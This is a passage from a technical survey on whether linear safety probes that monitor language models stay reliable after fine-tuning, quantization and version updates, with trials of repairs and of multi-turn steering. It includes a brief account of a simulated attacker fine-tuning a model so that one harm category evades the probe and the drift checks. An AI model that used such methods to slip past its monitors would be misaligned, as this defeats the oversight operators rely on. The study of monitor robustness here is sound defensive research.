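A third of these cells involve quantization, which did little damage, so the rates for fine-tuning alone are higher. Probes for personal information had 360 big drops, at most 16 of them from quantization. Fine-tuning therefore caused a big drop in at least 344 of the 420 fine-tuning cells for these probes, or 82%.

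Duan offers two reasons why these probes are so fragile. First, personal information is a narrow feature of the text, and the model may store it in directions along which activations vary little and which training easily disturbs. Second, some of the fine-tuning trained the models to handle such text differently. The second reason can't explain much, because in a later test with three of the updates, the probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 after every update, whether or not it concerned privacy. These probes were also the weakest to begin with, so a fall of 0.15 was enough to take them below 0.70, whereas the best probes would have had to lose 0.29.

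The order changes at the strict threshold in the last column, where the high-stakes probes lost the most and the personal-information probes came third. That column is less reliable because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so one or two of them determine where a 1% threshold lies. The high-stakes prompts were also synthetic, and Duan treats their results as a diagnostic, not as an estimate for real use.

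### Predicting which probes will fail

Checking every probe after every update takes labelled prompts and computing time. Duan therefore tried to predict each probe's AUROC loss from facts available before testing it on the updated model. These included the property the probe detects, the layer, the kind of update, the probe's original accuracy, and geometric features of the original activations, such as the distance between the two class averages. Duan trained standard machine-learning models, including random forests, on some cells and used them to predict the loss in others.

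A much simpler way to predict what LoRA will do to, say, a harmfulness probe at layer 12 is to look up the average loss of harmfulness probes at that layer in earlier tests. Duan compared the best learned predictor with the best of eight such lookup tables, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of losses is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order. To succeed, the learned predictor had to beat the tables by at least 0.05 in two or more of four tests.

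| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One property | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

The predictor met this standard but fell short of the margin on a model it had not been trained on. Only two models were available, so it was trained on one and tested on the other. An operator with a new model would therefore gain little by using the predictor instead of simple averages.

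The predictor's advantage over lookup tables on new updates may be overstated. When the test left out a LoRA update, the merged version of the same update, which had nearly identical results, stayed in the training data. The predictor's inputs included what each update was meant to teach, so it could use the merged version's results, while a lookup table that had never seen the update had to use a broader average. Choosing the best of 16 predictor setups but only the best of eight tables also slightly favours the predictor, which matters because its margin on new properties is narrow.

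In a separate comparison of the predictor's inputs, basic facts about the property, layer, model and update gave a correlation of 0.669. Adding the geometric measures and the probe's original accuracy raised it only to 0.703. Still, when only 30% of the cells could be rechecked, choosing them by the predictor's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide what to test first, not as a substitute for testing.

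### A partial repeat with a different result

Even the most stable of these probes may not always be stable. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used the same collection of dangerous prompts and safe prompts that sound dangerous. They used LoRA and QLoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5 3B and 7B on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Ordinary frozen probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on average, whereas Duan's probes for the same property had median losses of at most 0.01 in the later test with three updates.

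Part of the gap may come from averaging. Bakker and Louizos report means over six layers, and one bad layer can lower a mean much more than a median. Quantizing the 3B model lowered their probes' AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04 on average, and most of that drop came from a single layer. The refusal examples also came from a different dataset. On the 7B model, quantization changed AUROC by less than 0.005, in line with the larger benchmark.

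Bakker and Louizos also tested a kind of probe that loses less. It describes each prompt by how similar its activation is to those of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. For each anchor *a*, the probe receives the angle

arccos(*h·a* / (|*h*| |*a*|)),

where *h* is the prompt's activation and *a* the anchor's. In the best version, *h* and *a* each join the activations of six layers into one long vector. This probe lost at most 0.012 on the 7B model and 0.03 to 0.04 on the 3B model.

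Rotating every activation in the same way would leave these angles unchanged, but that does not explain the result, because the anchors' activations came from the old model and recomputing them with the updated model did not reliably help. Combining layers may matter more. Anchored probes that used one layer at a time lost 0.065 to 0.13 on the 7B model, in most cases more than ordinary probes lost. The ordinary probes also read one layer each, so the comparison does not show how well an ordinary probe would do with all six layers.

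An anchored probe can also run on a model with a different architecture, because its number of inputs depends only on the number of anchors. For detecting unsafe replies, probes transferred between unrelated models had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.84 on two datasets, compared with 0.95 and 0.88 for anchored probes trained on the target model. Results on three newer model families ranged from 0.58 to 0.88. Transferring an anchored probe to a replacement model can therefore produce a usable probe, but not reliably.

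### A threshold set for 1% false alarms

All these results concern ranking. Shire and Kim measured what happens when the operator's threshold stays fixed. They used 16 updates between publicly released models: six steps from a base model to its chat version, five stages of later training, and five new versions of an existing model. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, which gives 18 combinations of update and dataset.

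Shire and Kim's probe took as input the average activation over the prompt's tokens, at the layer that best separated held-out prompts before the update. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to the updated model. With 1,000 harmless prompts, only about ten lie above such a threshold, so chance affects where it falls. To reduce this effect, they split the harmless prompts 1,000 different ways into a set for choosing the threshold and a set for testing it, and averaged the results.

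The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cells and at least halved in one. The table shows seven of the 18.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | True positives before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71%, 90% | 0.973, 0.976 |
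| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 1.05 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The factor in the table is slightly higher than the ratio of these two figures because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions.) At these rates, a service with a million harmless requests would get about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. In all ten cells where false alarms at least doubled, the monitor also caught more harmful prompts.

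The last row is more dangerous. Detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while false alarms almost disappeared.

AUROC moved by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells, and none met Duan's criteria for a big drop or an operational failure. The change in the false positive rate also depended on the threshold. With a target of 5% false positives, the rate at least doubled in five cells and fell by more than half in one. In five other cells, the rate rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, compared with 2.1 to 3.2 at the stricter threshold. These cells account for most of the difference between the two thresholds in how many cells at least doubled.

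After some updates, probe errors increased most on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When Mistral was updated from a base to a chat model, the share of these prompts flagged at one middle layer rose from 5.3% to 48%. Tsatsos found a similar but smaller rise. At the default threshold, probes fitted to four base models flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on those models, and 38% to 68% on versions trained on a stronger model's reasoning. On the same independent set of prompts, the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.042 in either direction.

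### How far the counts can be trusted

Eleven of the 18 cells were damaged, but this is not a reliable estimate of the usual rate for model updates because the first nine cells were not chosen by a rule fixed in advance. Eight of those nine were damaged, compared with three of the nine that Shire and Kim chose by a rule they had recorded beforehand. Among the eight updates from one chat-trained model to another, one at least doubled the false-positive rate and one at least halved it.

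The two groups also differ in prompt format. In the first, chat models received plain text without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the rest of the conversation. In the second, they received prompts in their usual format, but in three cases the update changed that format, for example by adding a default system message. Two of the ten large increases come from these three cases.

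Shire and Kim also repeated the second group with probes that read the last position instead of the average. In two of the three cases, the false-positive rate now fell by at least half, and in the third it stayed within a factor of two. The direction of the error can therefore depend on how the probe reads the prompt, although they also chose new layers and probe settings for the repeat.

Five of the updates changed the model's configuration along with its weights. One of these, the Mistral update that halved detection, altered how the model encodes token positions. It kept the same prompt format, so a format change cannot explain the drop in detection.

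### Two numbers that account for the change

Shire and Kim asked whether changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores could account for the new false-positive rate. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of these scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities after it. Their two-moment model moves each old score *x* to

*x*′ = μ₁ + (*x* − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new scores reach the old threshold. A prompt that was two standard deviations above the average stays two standard deviations above it.

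Suppose harmless prompts' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with the threshold at 2.326, and an update changes the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.3. A prompt that scored 2 now scores 0.5 + 2 × 1.3 = 3.1 and raises an alarm. Every harmless prompt that used to score above (2.326 − 0.5)/1.3 ≈ 1.40 now does too. If the scores are normally distributed, that is 8% of harmless prompts. If only the mean had changed, it would have been 3.4%.

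Before computing any scores for the second group of updates, Shire and Kim recorded how well they expected the model to fit. They then tested it in 63 cells, covering several layers for each update. The modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of cells, compared with 73% for a model that used only the shift in the mean.

Many of those cells were easy to fit because they hardly changed. In the 22 cells where the false-positive rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model was close enough in 17, and the shift in average score alone was close enough in nine. Correcting only the average, and not the spread, would therefore leave many monitors away from their target false-positive rate. The two-moment model can only describe a change after the update, because it needs the updated model's scores on the same prompts.

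### A check without new labels

The same two numbers can warn an operator. The estimated-rate check takes the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold T, runs them through the updated model, and computes

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

If the scores are normally distributed, G is the expected false-positive rate after the update divided by the expected rate before it. The check raises a warning when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, G is about 8. Real scores may not be normally distributed, but the resulting error affects both the numerator and the denominator and may partly cancel.

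Shire and Kim tested this on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group, and measured the actual damage on separate harmless prompts. About two-thirds of the combinations were damaged on average.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule (a fall of 0.05, or a value below 0.70) | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
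| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between the old and new score distributions. It detected slightly more of the damage but also flagged nearly half of the undamaged cases, because many score changes don't affect the few prompts near the threshold.

The AUROC rule did poorly partly because "damage" here means a changed false-positive rate, which AUROC does not measure. Operators still need labelled prompts to check whether the ranking has deteriorated. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold is simpler than using the formula and worked about as well.

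Comparing the two models' activations is a poor substitute for retesting the probe. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a standard similarity score for the activations was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled. Tsatsos found that the angle between old and new safety directions did not predict the change in AUROC. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", had turned by similar amounts. A probe's confidence may also be a poor indicator of failure. When Sahoo and colleagues added artificial drift, AUROC fell to chance but average confidence fell by only 14%.

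The estimated-rate check can also miss failures because it uses only harmless prompts. Shire and Kim exploited this by simulating an attacker who controls the update and fine-tunes the model to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm. For one of three categories, three of five attempts cut detection by at least ten percentage points without triggering the check or the AUROC rule.

The researchers detected all three of these attempts with a secret set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category. They designed this defence after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker tried to evade it.

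### Safety training moved scores more

To compare kinds of training data, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA on one general dataset and two safety datasets, for 25, 100 or 400 steps. The table shows the results after 25 steps. The second column gives the typical factor by which the false-positive rate rose above or fell below its 1% target across layers. The last two columns describe the average movement of harmless activations at layer 12, with its length measured in units of each coordinate's standard deviation.

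| Training data | Typical error factor | False-positive rate at worst layer | Cosine with probe direction | Length of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 1.6 | 1.6% | −0.001 | 29 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10 | 21% | 0.041 | 51 |
| HH-harmless (safety) | 14 | 34% | 0.059 | 59 |

All three movements were within four degrees of a right angle to the probe's direction. The part of each movement that affects the score, found by multiplying the last two columns, is about 2.1 and 3.5 units for the safety datasets and almost nothing for the general one. A random movement would have had an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. Shire and Kim interpret these results as safety training moving harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, though they have not shown that this is the cause.

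The difference between safety and general data also held after 100 and 400 steps. The errors were largest after only 25 steps, so probes are worth checking even after a short fine-tuning run.

Each result comes from a single training run. Some HH-harmless conversations contained prompts from the test set, but the same effect appears with PKU-SafeRLHF, which had no exact overlap with it. Harmfulness probes in Duan's benchmark also lost accuracy mainly after safety training, and lost little after privacy training.

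### Early and late stages of training

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in stages, beginning with supervised fine-tuning. In Shire and Kim's results for OLMo 2, that first stage multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9, although the prompt format changed at the same time. The two later stages raised the rate by only 5% and 6%. In another model, Tulu 3, two later stages reduced the rate by 22% and 10%.

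Other researchers found a similar pattern at about the same time. Shire and Kim summarise an anonymous paper from October 2026, *The Base Case*, which tested frozen probes across the training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Apertus 8B. The probes' rankings held up, but a threshold set for 5% false positives drifted, though less when the model had already been through post-training. Another anonymous paper, *Fighting the Drift*, compared frozen and refitted probes on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3 4B and found that most of the gap between them had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

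Reinforcement learning, often the last stage of training, may change activations very little. In a preliminary test by Tsatsos, activations after reinforcement learning alone had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after training on a stronger model's reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning had changed too little to be useful for studying transfer.

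A monitor fitted to a finished chat model can still fail after an update. The Mistral update that halved detection was from one chat model to the next, and Duan's LoRA updates all started from chat models. A model released under a new version number may also have changed by much more than one extra stage of training would change it.

According to Shire and Kim, a third anonymous paper found that a frozen probe could keep its AUROC after compression even though the refusal behaviour it was supposed to guard had changed. At a fixed threshold, the probe also flagged fewer prompts after pruning, which removes some of the weights. Duan's reassuring results cover only quantization.

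### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The different measures explain only part of the disagreement. Shire and Kim also computed AUROC, which hardly changed, while Duan found that it fell by a median of 0.037 after LoRA. The two benchmarks also used different updates. When Shire and Kim made their own LoRA updates, the median drop was about 0.009 and the largest was 0.047.

The choice of layer seems to matter a lot. Duan tested the same six layers in every model, including layers where a probe may not work very well. Shire and Kim based their main results on the layer that performed best before each update. At other layers in their data, AUROC fell by up to 0.106.

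Shire and Kim also regularised their probes more strongly, meaning that training kept the weights small. When they used the common default setting instead, the largest loss rose from 0.106 to 0.157. A weakly regularised probe can rely more on small, accidental differences between its training examples, which an update may easily disturb. Having fewer training prompts would make this problem worse, and Duan's probes had at most about 600 each, compared with 3,200 for Shire and Kim's.

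The part of the prompt that a probe reads may matter too. Averaging over many tokens smooths out changes that affect only some of them, but Duan's probes read a single token. When Shire and Kim switched to the last position, AUROC for OLMo 2's first training stage fell by 0.048, just short of a big drop, instead of rising by 0.003.

An operator could therefore probably reduce ranking losses by choosing the layer carefully, regularising strongly and averaging over tokens. These steps do not protect the threshold, because false alarms rose fifteenfold for the probes Shire and Kim built this way. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network did not help much either, as the false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine cells where they tried it.

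The studies also differ in which properties they monitored. Shire and Kim tested only harmfulness, while nearly half of Duan's big drops came from probes for personal information. But harmfulness probes also had big drops in more than a third of Duan's cells, so the choice of property cannot fully explain the difference in results. Shire and Kim say they cannot separate the effects of the model, the data, the task and the amount of training, and they leave the remaining difference unexplained.

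## Trials of repairs for outdated probes

Duan and Shire and Kim also tested repairs for probes that an update had damaged. The repairs range from changing only the threshold, which takes the least work, to training a new probe, which takes the most. A new probe is unnecessary if the old one still ranks prompts correctly.

### A new threshold from stored harmless prompts

To reset the threshold, the operator takes the harmless prompts originally used to set it, runs them through the updated model and scores them with the old probe. The new threshold is the score that 1% of them reach or exceed. This needs no new labels, but the operator must have kept the prompts, because their old scores can't be reused.

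Shire and Kim re-set the threshold for the nine combinations of update and dataset in their first group. The false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target with stored prompts, and to between 0.96 and 1.02 times with fresh ones. These figures are averages over many random splits of the prompts, and a single re-set is less exact. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the resulting rate has a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points, so an operator could easily get 0.7% or 1.3%. With 5,000 prompts, the standard deviation would be about 0.14 points.

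A new threshold does not always restore the old detection rate. After Mistral 7B's update from a base to a chat model, the share of harmful prompts that the monitor caught with a new threshold fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on the Aegis 2.0 dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% on WildGuardMix. In the remaining seven combinations, the detection rate stayed close to its old level or rose.

The stored prompts also have to resemble the harmless prompts that the monitor will see. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between models and set a threshold for 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the moved probes had a false-alarm rate of 31%. Probes trained on the target model reached 27%, so moving the probes was not the main cause. When the researchers set the threshold on half of the dangerous-sounding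 prompts, the rate on the other half was about 5%. The operator must also trust the reference prompts used in any of these repairs, since anyone who can tamper with them can weaken the repaired monitor.

An operator without stored harmless prompts could set the new threshold on unlabelled traffic, keeping the share of flagged prompts constant. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful and the monitor catches 40% of it, with 1% false positives. It flags about 1.4% of all traffic, so the new threshold should also flag 1.4%. In Shire and Kim's tests, this gave 0.98 to 1.09 times the target when the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When that share rose to 5% after the update, harmful prompts took up more of the flagged 1.4%, which pushed the threshold up. Detection on Aegis fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%, so the method makes a monitor less sensitive when attacks become more common.

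### New averages and spreads

Shire and Kim's probe standardises each coordinate of an activation before applying its weights:

z_j = (h_j − m_j) / s_j,

where m_j and s_j are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j over the probe's training prompts. Restandardisation computes these two numbers again from the updated model's activations and leaves the weights and threshold alone.

Replacing the means adds the same constant to every score, so it can correct a uniform shift but not a poor ranking. Replacing the standard deviations can change the ranking, because it changes each coordinate's weight. Across the seven updates tested on Aegis, replacing the means alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement.

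How well restandardisation works depends heavily on the mix of prompts. When Shire and Kim ran the original training prompts, half of which were harmful, through the updated model, restandardisation brought the false positive rate to 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. When they used simulated traffic with only 1% harmful prompts, the rate was 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on Aegis and 22 to 24 times on WildGuardMix. In eight of the nine combinations, this was worse than no repair.

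The worked example from the mathematics of frozen probes shows why. Harmless scores average 0, harmful scores average 3, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.326. The average score is 1.5 in a balanced training set but only 0.03 in traffic with 1% harmful prompts. Restandardising on that traffic moves its average to 1.5, which raises every score by 1.47. False positives then increase from 1% to about 20%, even if the update changed nothing. The error grows with the distance between the classes, which may be why the overshoot was larger on WildGuardMix, where the probes separated harmful from harmless prompts better.

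An operator who still has the balanced training set usually has its labels as well, and could refit the probe instead.

### Mapping new activations to old ones

In realignment, the operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both the old and the updated model. For each prompt, let *h* be the old activation and *h*′ the new one, after subtracting each model's average. The operator then looks for a matrix A that makes A*h*′ close to *h*, so that the frozen probe can take A*h*′ as input. Researchers use the same idea to keep brain-computer interfaces working as recorded signals change.

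The mapping adds almost no computation when the monitor runs. Because *w*·(A*h*′) equals (Aᵀ*w*)·*h*′, the operator can compute the weights Aᵀ*w* once, adjust the constant for the two averages, and use the result as an ordinary linear probe.

A ridge map minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large entries in A:

Σ ‖*h* − A*h*′‖² + λ‖A‖².

If the rows of H and H′ hold the paired activations, the solution is

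A = HᵀH′(H′ᵀH′ + λI)⁻¹.

An orthogonal map, also called a Procrustes map, minimises only the squared error but may do nothing except rotate and reflect. Its solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

HᵀH′ = UΣVᵀ, A = UVᵀ.

Duan tested realignment in 216 cells, which covered the four monitored properties after three fine-tuning updates. Duan fitted the maps on prompts separate from the test prompts but does not specify the fitting method. In 105 cells, the frozen probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111.

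Duan counts a repair as successful if it recovers at least half of the lost AUROC or raises AUROC above 0.70. This standard is lenient because a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would need to regain only 0.05 to meet the first condition, and it is already above 0.70 without any repair.

The repaired probes did much better than the criterion required. Probes for personal information needed repair in 51 of 54 cells. They had lost 0.13 to 0.15 from an original AUROC of 0.855, and realignment restored them to 0.853 to 0.861. Harmfulness probes needed repair in 27 of 54 cells and reached 0.954 to 0.958 after realignment, slightly above their original 0.951. Duan reports the best label-free result in each case, so these figures may be a little optimistic.

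Duan also tried random rotations, and maps fitted after shuffling the pairs so that old and new activations came from different prompts. Probes did much worse with either than with no realignment. Realignment therefore depends on fitting the map to activations from the same prompts in both models.

The trial does not show how realignment compares with more demanding repairs. Duan planned to try those only if realignment failed, starting with recalibrating the scores, then training on a few labels, and finally full retraining. The trial also measured ranking, not the false-alarm rate at the old threshold.

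Shire and Kim fitted ridge and orthogonal maps on stored harmless prompts, then measured the false-positive rate with each. They tested 27 cases, nine from each of two groups of public updates and nine from their own LoRA runs. The rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the orthogonal map.

After realignment, AUROC still met an adaptation of Duan's criterion in every case. But the frozen probes had already met it before realignment, so these trials did not test whether realignment can repair a ranking. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore still set a new threshold on the mapped scores.

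In *Fighting the Drift*, the anonymous paper on stages of training, ranking recovered less completely than in Duan's study. According to Shire and Kim's summary, realignment closed much of the gap between frozen and refitted probes, but it sometimes fell short of refitting or did worse than leaving the probe frozen.

### Why a closer fit can make a worse probe

Ridge maps can distort scores because they shrink some directions more than others. Suppose an update leaves one coordinate unchanged, and that coordinate is uncorrelated with the others. The ridge map multiplies it by V/(V + λ), where V is the sum of its squared values over all prompts. With λ = 1, a coordinate with V = 9 keeps 90% of its size, while one with V = 0.25 keeps only 20%. A probe that relies on the smaller coordinate loses most of its signal, even though the map's total error is small.

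Alpman and Altun found this pattern when they moved probes between six models from four families. They fitted maps on 600 ordinary sentences and then on up to 20,000. Ridge maps and neural networks reproduced the activations for such sentences more closely than orthogonal maps did, but the probes worked better with orthogonal maps. When the maps were fitted on 600 sentences, the median AUROC over four tasks was 0.88 for orthogonal maps and between 0.81 and 0.85 for ridge maps and neural networks.

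With 20,000 sentences, the quarter of directions with the most variance contained 97.3% of the total. A probe for correct answers to math problems had about 40% of its squared weight outside that quarter. The ridge map shrank the quarter with the least variance 7.1 times as strongly as the quarter with the most.

This may also explain the ridge map's poor results in Shire and Kim's trial, but their evidence is mixed. In a separate comparison on seven updates, the orthogonal map kept false positives closer to the target on six updates with weakly regularised probes, but on only two with the more strongly regularised probes from their main tests.

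The choice of sentences matters too. Alpman and Altun replaced 600 sentences of English prose with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages. This raised the AUROC of difference-of-means probes from 0.78 to 0.89 on one test of malicious instructions, but made little difference on the four main tasks.

These models were trained separately, so the exact figures may not apply to an updated version of one model. Updating a model usually changes it less than replacing it would, so realignment should be easier.

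### Anchored probes

An operator can also choose a probe that is less sensitive to updates. Bakker and Louizos's anchored probes, which take as input a prompt's similarity to a fixed set of examples, lost less AUROC after fine-tuning than ordinary probes did. Quantization lowered their AUROC by at most 0.004. They were also accurate before any update, with AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.995 on the two models.

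The measure of similarity affects how well the probes hold up. On the smaller model, Bakker and Louizos found a loss after fine-tuning of 0.06–0.08 when they used the cosine between two activations, compared with 0.03–0.04 when they used the angle. The two versions had been about equally accurate before the update.

Bakker and Louizos did not measure false alarms at a fixed threshold after these updates, so an anchored probe may still need a new threshold.

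Realignment may work better than anchors for moving a probe to an entirely different model. In Alpman and Altun's comparison, logistic probes had a median AUROC of 0.82 when realigned with orthogonal maps and 0.71 with anchors. At a 5% false alarm rate, the realigned probes caught 50.7% of dangerous prompts and the anchored ones caught 6.2%. The anchored version also had to read every layer and store about 148 megabytes of activations, while a realigned probe reads one layer and needs only a few kilobytes.

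### Refitting with labels

A refitted probe needs labelled texts. It also needs a new threshold, because its scores are on a different scale. If the original texts are still available, refitting takes little effort, and Alpman and Altun recommend it over realigning an old probe. They see realignment as useful mainly when the texts have been deleted or cannot be shared.

Training a new probe on a few labelled examples can work better than realigning the old one. In one set of experiments, a probe realigned with 600 unlabelled sentences performed about as well on the mathematics task as a probe trained on 57 labelled examples from the new model. On the other three tasks, between 4 and 21 labelled examples were enough to match the realigned probe.

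Duan's refitted probes usually recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC. Shire and Kim's refitted probes separated prompts about as well on the updated models as the original probes had on the old ones, with a median AUROC difference of 0.002. Their frozen probes had lost almost no AUROC at the chosen layer, so refitting had little to recover.

Old labels may be wrong after an update if they describe what the model does rather than what the text contains. Alpman and Altun tested probes that predict whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user. Logistic probes trained on the target model had an AUROC of 0.82, while those transferred from another model had 0.62. Part of the loss occurred because the models gave in to the user on different prompts. After an update that changes such behaviour, an operator would have to collect and label new answers.

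### Choosing a repair

Suppose an operator applying the Mistral update has 1,000 stored harmless prompts and 2,000 labelled harmful ones, and the monitor behaves as it did in Shire and Kim's tests on Aegis.

| Stage | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.01% | 39.6% |
| After the update, old threshold | 15.12% | 79.1% |
| After the update, new threshold | about 1% | 35.1% |

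After the update, the number of stored harmless prompts that raise an alarm rises from about 10 to 151. The prompts have not changed, so a change in traffic cannot be the cause. The operator then finds that AUROC on labelled prompts has fallen only from 0.917 to 0.911. The probe still ranks prompts almost as well as before, so the first repair to try is a new threshold.

The operator then rescores the labelled harmful prompts. The repaired monitor flags about 702 of them, down from the original 792. Its alarm rate is back to normal, but it misses about 90 more harmful prompts than before the update.

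If the probe misses too many prompts, the operator can accept more false alarms or try refitting. Refitting may not help much here, since the old probe still ranks the prompts almost as well as before. The operator may need a better probe design or a second classifier.

The choice would be different for one of Duan's personal-information probes, whose AUROC fell from about 0.855 to 0.71. A new threshold could correct the alarm rate but not how the probe ranks texts. The operator should refit the probe if labelled texts are available and realign it if they are not, then set a new threshold and check detection again. This check must use labelled prompts that were not used for refitting, or the result will look too good.

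A small set of labelled prompts can reveal a loss without measuring it accurately. When Shire and Kim used such a set to detect attacks on a monitor, the estimated loss was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual loss in only five of nine cases.

### Changes within a conversation

None of these trials tested a repair on a conversation that reverses a probe. All of the repairs depend on the property keeping its meaning, and the simpler ones also depend on the old direction remaining useful. If a probe reverses on only some questions, as in the chakra conversation, neither a new threshold nor a change of sign can restore the ranking for all the questions.

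Realignment is also harder when representations shift during a conversation, because there is no old and new model to compare. An operator could instead fit a map on pairs of activations for the same question, with and without the earlier conversation. That map would estimate what the activation would have been without the conversation. If the conversation had led the model to adopt a harmful character, the map might remove the change that a monitor should detect.

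Of these repairs, only refitting has related evidence, and the results are mixed. Adding deliberately wrong answers to the training data helped von Klinski and colleagues' probe under short role instructions but did not stop Lampinen and colleagues' probe from reversing in longer conversations.

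## Trials of steering over many turns and after further training

Steering can get worse during a conversation even if the vector's meaning stays the same, because it changes activations that later tokens build on. A probe only reads activations, so a wrong score at one token does not affect later tokens.

### How steering builds up

When a model processes a token, each attention block computes two vectors, a key and a value, from the token's activation. The key helps determine how much weight later tokens give this one, and the value holds what they take from it. The model stores both in the attention cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. If an engineer adds a steering vector after layer 20, the keys and values from layer 21 onwards come from steered activations. These affect every later token, which usually receives the steering vector directly as well.

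Suppose each user message has 100 tokens, each reply has 300, and the engineer steers every token of the replies. At the start of the first reply, the model reads no steered tokens. At the start of the second, 300 of the 500 earlier tokens are steered, and at the start of the twentieth, 5,700 of 7,700 are, or 74%. A steering strength that worked well for single replies may then be too high. If the engineer steered only one reply token in 25, the share at the start of the twentieth reply would be about 3%.

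The effects of steering also build up through the text. If steering makes the model repeat a phrase, the phrase stays in the conversation even if the cache is cleared, and it makes further repetition more likely.

### Keeping the concept but losing fluency

A steered conversation can fail because the intended effect fades or because the text breaks down. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured these failures separately over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B. They tried to make the model bring one of five concepts, such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation, into its replies. They tested each method in 30 conversations, using follow-up messages from a fixed list that suited any subject. A language model rated every reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The table gives the percentage of replies that scored at least 1,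 averaged over the first three and the last three turns.

| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace method | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Mean-difference vector | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

The mean-difference vector kept its effect on the concept, but the model fell into repetition loops. With the system prompt, the text stayed fluent but the concept faded. A test that measured only the concept would have missed the repetition loops.

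The subspace method tries to remove whatever else the training examples have in common, such as a topic or writing style. It computes

*v* = P(μₜ − μ_G),

where μₜ is the average activation for the target concept and μ_G is the average of the means for all concepts. The matrix P keeps only the directions along which the target's activations spread out more than those of the other concepts. To find them, Xenos and colleagues take the leading eigenvectors of Sₜ − rS̄. Here Sₜ measures the target's spread around μ_G, S̄ is the average spread of the other concepts, and r sets how strongly to penalise shared variation.

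A separate test drew about 90% of the training examples from one topic. Without P, the vector's cosine with that topic's direction was 0.849, and its steering score fell by 46%. With P, the figures were 0.071 and 12%. In a long conversation, an unwanted component like this would enter the cache with every steered token. That may be why the vector made with P lasted longer, but the 20-turn trial did not test this explanation.

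The comparison has other weaknesses. The mean-difference vector already performed poorly in the first three turns. Xenos and colleagues chose each method's settings using only the first reply, and a lower strength might have kept the vector's text fluent for longer. The subspace method's final lead over the system prompt, 80% to 71%, is also uncertain because each figure covers only about 90 replies from 30 conversations.

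### An adaptive method that fades

*DIAL* (2026) replaces the fixed vector with a small trained network. For each token, the network uses the text of an instruction and the 16 most recent edited activations to choose a direction *u* of length 1 and a threshold τ. It then changes the activation *h* to

*h* + max(0, τ − *u·h*)*u*,

and adjusts the length of the result. An activation that already reaches the threshold stays as it is, as in activation capping.

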